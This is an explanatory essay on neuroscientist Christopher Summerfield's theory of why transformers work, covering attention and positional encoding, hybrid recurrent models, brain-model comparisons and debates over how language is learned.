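In January 2023 Summerfield told the Brain Inspired podcast that nobody knew why transformers were so good, but that the step change in generative models since 2019 "is not just about scale, it's about the transformer". He then offered a theory of what the transformer adds, which he called "sort of my theory", though he gave much of the credit to the neuroscientists James Whittington and Tim Behrens.

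### What and where

The theory starts from the primate brain, where one stream of visual processing deals mainly with what an object is and another with where it is. Summerfield thinks this separation helps people reason about new arrangements of things. His example is the number three. Someone who understands "three" can recognise three of anything, including objects they have never seen, so the knowledge can't depend on what the objects are. It is hard to see how a neural network could learn this, because the network learns statistical links between inputs and outputs, and new objects were not among the inputs it learned from.

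This is why he traced the idea to movements of the hands or eyes. Tracking those movements gives the brain a code for location that stays the same whatever the objects are.

Summerfield thought the transformer had a similar advantage. An LSTM receives words one at a time, so it never has to represent their order explicitly. A transformer takes in a whole stretch of text along with each item's position, and learns how contents and positions relate. In his view this was why a transformer-based image generator could draw a blue tomato on top of a pink banana, which as far as he knew other designs couldn't do.

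### How attention handles word order

Attention is the operation that relates the words to one another. From each word $i$ the network computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of one word with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

$a_{ij} = \dfrac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$

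Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from becoming too large. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the bottom of the fraction makes the weights add up to 1.

Take "dog bites man", and suppose that the scores for "bites" are 1 with "dog", 0 with itself and 2 with "man". The weights are then about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the output for "bites" is

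$0.24\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.09\,v_{\text{bites}} + 0.67\,v_{\text{man}}$

In "man bites dog", the same three terms appear in a different order, but their sum is the same. The outputs for "dog" and "man" don't change either, so the network can't distinguish who bit whom.

One remedy is a position code, which adds information about position to each word's vector or to the comparison between query and key. Another is a mask that sets the weights on later words to zero, because a model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word in advance. With the mask, "bites" can draw on "dog" in one sentence and "man" in the other. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that this mask makes it possible to train a transformer without position codes.

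One layer of masked attention may not be enough. A full stop at the end of either sentence follows the same three words, so the first layer gives it the same output in both. But that layer gives the three words different vectors in the two sentences, and a second layer can use the difference. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) therefore concludes that a next-word predictor with several layers doesn't need position codes.

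### Testing the theory

A transformer can therefore work without the explicit position code that Summerfield emphasised, though it learns less well. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), researchers trained two transformers on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one with a position code and one without. The model with the code made better predictions throughout training. The model without it could in principle have recovered every position from the mask, but it was slower to develop attention patterns that depended on position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that a model with only a mask learned to favour the beginning of a sequence when that suited the data, but could not learn to favour the end.

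Even when a transformer has a position code, it may not keep what and where apart. Many leading models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use a rotary code, which turns pairs of entries in the query and key through angles that depend on position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrite the resulting score as

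$\sum_c \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos\big((s-t)\theta_c + \phi_{k,c} - \phi_{q,c}\big)$

where $t$ and $s$ are the positions of the query and key, $\theta_c$ sets how fast pair $c$ turns, and $\mu$ and $\phi$ are the length and starting angle of each pair. The starting angles come from the words' content, so content can change the distance at which two words match best. The researchers, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, removed those angles from the formula.

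They tested the change on a task in which a model must find, for instance, the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string. Accuracy rose from 11 to 95 per cent. The benefit for ordinary language was much smaller. In their largest model, with 774 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) fell from 15.85 to 15.45.

This supports Summerfield's view that separating "what" from "where" is useful. But a clean separation is unlikely to explain the success of language models, since many succeeded with a code that mixes the two.

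Training may produce some of this separation without special design. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, cite evidence that trained transformers store position and meaning in nearly independent parts of their vectors. They built a small model designed to keep the two separate. It did about as well as ordinary versions on standard tests, and its representations were better on 42 of 65 linguistic measures. The position part also learned to mark sentences and paragraphs, a more abstract kind of "where" than a word's place in a line.

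### Models that are only partly transformers

Some recent models bring back recurrence, the step-by-step updating of a memory that LSTMs used. The clearest comparison comes from Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They took a transformer with 7 billion parameters and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, leaving the model otherwise largely the same. Each recurrent layer updates a memory $S$ by the rule

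$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down the old memory. The bracket revises what the memory already held for the key $k_t$, though the $I$ inside it would leave the memory unchanged on its own. The last term adds new information. This rule resembles the gating rule in the LSTM but is more elaborate.

The hybrid matched the original transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues removed the rotary position code late in training, reasoning that the recurrent layers already conveyed word order. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 without the code and 76.9 with it, while the transformer scored 70.9. The best version had used the code for most of its training, but during the test it got word order from recurrence, the implicit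 method that Summerfield had contrasted with the transformer's explicit one.

Much larger models use similar designs. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists it among models that use full attention in only a minority of their layers. Raschka (2026) writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the model omits position codes.

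All of these models keep some attention. A recurrent memory has a fixed size, which makes it hard to copy or recall details from a long text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that attention layers in hybrid models retrieve earlier information, while the recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers search for. Summerfield's claim that the transformer mattered is therefore better supported than his explanation of why it did. The evidence is also consistent with a weaker version of his explanation, that a network needs to represent what and where but can learn to do so without an explicit code.

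Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gave a simpler explanation in Brain Inspired's *BI 198 Tony Zador* (2024). He said that transformers succeeded basically because they suit GPUs, the chips used to train them. GPUs do many calculations at once, and attention can process all the words of a training text together, whereas older recurrent networks had to process them in order. The new recurrent layers avoid that bottleneck, and Olmo Hybrid trained about as fast as the transformer. Recurrence became competitive again once it ran efficiently on the same chips, which fits Zador's explanation.

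### Learned rules

By June 2025 Summerfield was emphasizing training more. In the interview transcribed by Metacast, he said that large-scale training can teach a network the computations needed for reasoning. He mentioned the transformer mainly to note that it is not recurrent, whereas brains mostly are, and that it "probably uses tricks to mimic" a recurrent design. In 2023 he had presented this same difference from brains as the transformer's strength.

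He connected this with the old dispute between rationalists and empiricists. In the 1950s the rationalist approach looked promising. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which Summerfield likes to call the first superintelligence, proved many of the theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and found more elegant proofs for some of them. But the approach struggled with the everyday world, which is full of exceptions. Summerfield concluded that reasoning is important, as the rationalists had thought, but that they were wrong about how a system acquires it.

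He said much the same of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who set out to find the rules that generate valid sentences. Summerfield agrees that language has rules, but thinks a learner can acquire them from experience. Calling them inborn, he argued, only raises the question of how they came to be inborn. He does accept that people have an evolved predisposition to learn language. Chimpanzees can carry out elaborate political manoeuvres, but they can't learn to produce structured sentences.

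The success of language models is good evidence that a general learning system can pick up grammar from enough text. It is weaker evidence about children, who hear far less language. A defender of Chomsky could accept all the results from language models and still hold that a child is born with much of grammar in place. The models also start with some built-in structure, since engineers chose their position codes, masks and recurrence.

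### How much language a learner needs

Critics often point out how much text language models need. Summerfield writes in his book that ChatGPT has had as much language as one person would get by learning continuously since the middle of the last ice age. But in the interview he called this comparison with human learning false. He described a model's training as "Lamarckian", after the discredited theory that animals pass on what they learn, because each round of training starts with everything the previous rounds taught. A child doesn't inherit its parents' memories, but evolution has prepared its brain to learn language, and a count of the words the child has heard leaves that preparation out.

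The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, but research by Zador and his colleagues suggests that evolution could still have passed on a good deal of ability, at least in vision. They used a small network to generate the connection strengths of a larger one that recognised images. The small network's description was 100 to 1,000 times more compact, yet the larger network performed almost as well as the trained original without further learning.

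Summerfield's reply shows that the usual comparison is unfair, but it doesn't show that the models learn efficiently. Nobody inherits English vocabulary, yet a child learns it from far fewer sentences than a model does. He said himself that neither a person's lifetime nor the whole of evolution is a good match for a model's training, so the argument doesn't favour either side.

### Feedback and reinforcement

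Predicting text is only part of how developers train current models. In 2023 Summerfield was already excited about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fitted his doubts about simple reward functions. He compared it with how children gradually learn to read other people's reactions to them, and he wanted AI to be "exquisitely sensitive to social feedback" too. But he worried about models that reflected only the preferences of educated Westerners.

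By April 2026 he was also discussing reinforcement learning as a way to train step-by-step reasoning, according to the unSILOed Podcast's show notes. This often differs from training on human feedback, because when a maths problem has a known answer, developers can reward a model for getting it right without asking anyone what they prefer. The method is closer to the training of AlphaGo, which had a clear way to win. In 2025 he had credited the models' knowledge to how good "supervised learning" is. Reinforcement learning adds to that explanation, because a model may learn a great deal from predicting text and still need practice at solving problems.

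### Whether brains and models work alike

Neuroscience could have inspired AI, the two fields could have reached similar solutions independently, or neuroscience could help improve AI in future. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for another. Summerfield argues that neuroscience has influenced AI in general, but not that it inspired the transformer. In 2023 he suggested that the transformer's inventors and neuroscientists might have converged on similar ideas.

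Summerfield was at first cautious about the similarities researchers had found between transformers and brain activity, saying they were perhaps unsurprising if both were predicting the same thing. In 2025 he went further. He cited "striking similarities" in how brains and artificial networks represent meaning, and argued that the simplest explanation was that they share broad computational principles. He meant the general method of computation, not the biological details, since artificial networks lack the brain's many kinds of cells and synapses.

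The evidence for such similarities is mixed. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly all of the predictable brain activity in response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this to how the researchers had divided their data and to simple features, such as the tendency of each brain measurement to resemble the one before. In November 2026, *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Belanger et al., 2026) reported a more specific similarity. The response of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, to a word depended on the preceding words, and the weights of those words correlated with the weights in AI attention.

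Word order provides a harder test. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Some pairs used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's vectors were. They then calculated how well the two sets of similarities agreed. These were the results in the brain's language network for pairs that shared many words:

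| Type of model | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

The transformers did better than a model that ignored word order, but worse than the two that explicitly recorded who did what to whom. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. This counts against the idea that a transformer's vectors combine information about what and where as the brain does.

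When Fodor and colleagues directly asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, better than any other method, so their study doesn't show that transformers fail to understand word order. The top model in the table also relied on GPT-4 to identify each word's role. Even the best correlation with the scans was small, and the correlation between people's own ratings and the scans was close to zero, so it is hard to know which aspects of meaning the scans were picking up.

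Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that similar representations can help researchers choose between theories of how the brain works, but don't by themselves identify a mechanism. Even a close match can come from different mechanisms, as when a sundial and a wristwatch show the same time. Summerfield's appeal to the simplest explanation is reasonable as a guess, but it needs evidence about how the two systems compute, as well as what they represent.

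### What neuroscience can still offer

Zador, by contrast, called transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of neuroscience-inspired AI, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. Yet he is among the strongest advocates of using neuroscience to improve AI. People often tell him that engineers don't design aeroplanes by studying birds. He replies that this is fine for carrying cargo, but that anyone who wanted a machine to fly quietly through a forest and snatch a fish from the water would do well to study birds closely.

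One of the things he hopes to learn from animals is how to balance goals. Engineers commonly combine two goals by giving each a weight and adding them:

$\text{total} = \lambda_1 \times \text{goal}_1 + \lambda_2 \times \text{goal}_2$

Zador finds this brittle. A hungry animal looks for food, but its hunger temporarily stops mattering when a predator appears. He would like a robot that washes his dishes, avoids stepping on him and responds sensibly if the house catches fire. Animals have been evolving to handle competing goals like these for some 500 million years, while language has been evolving for perhaps a million at most.

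Summerfield's 2022 book has the subtitle "How Understanding the Brain Can Help Us Build AI", but in later interviews he used the brain more to explain AI's success than to tell engineers what to build. In April 2026 he said that real brains are "really messy", and that their success may have encouraged researchers to persist with neural networks until computers were powerful enough. The show notes for that episode also mention the question of how sleep lets people update what they know faster than current networks can. This is a plausible source of ideas, because people can build on what they learned the day before, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed between rounds of training.
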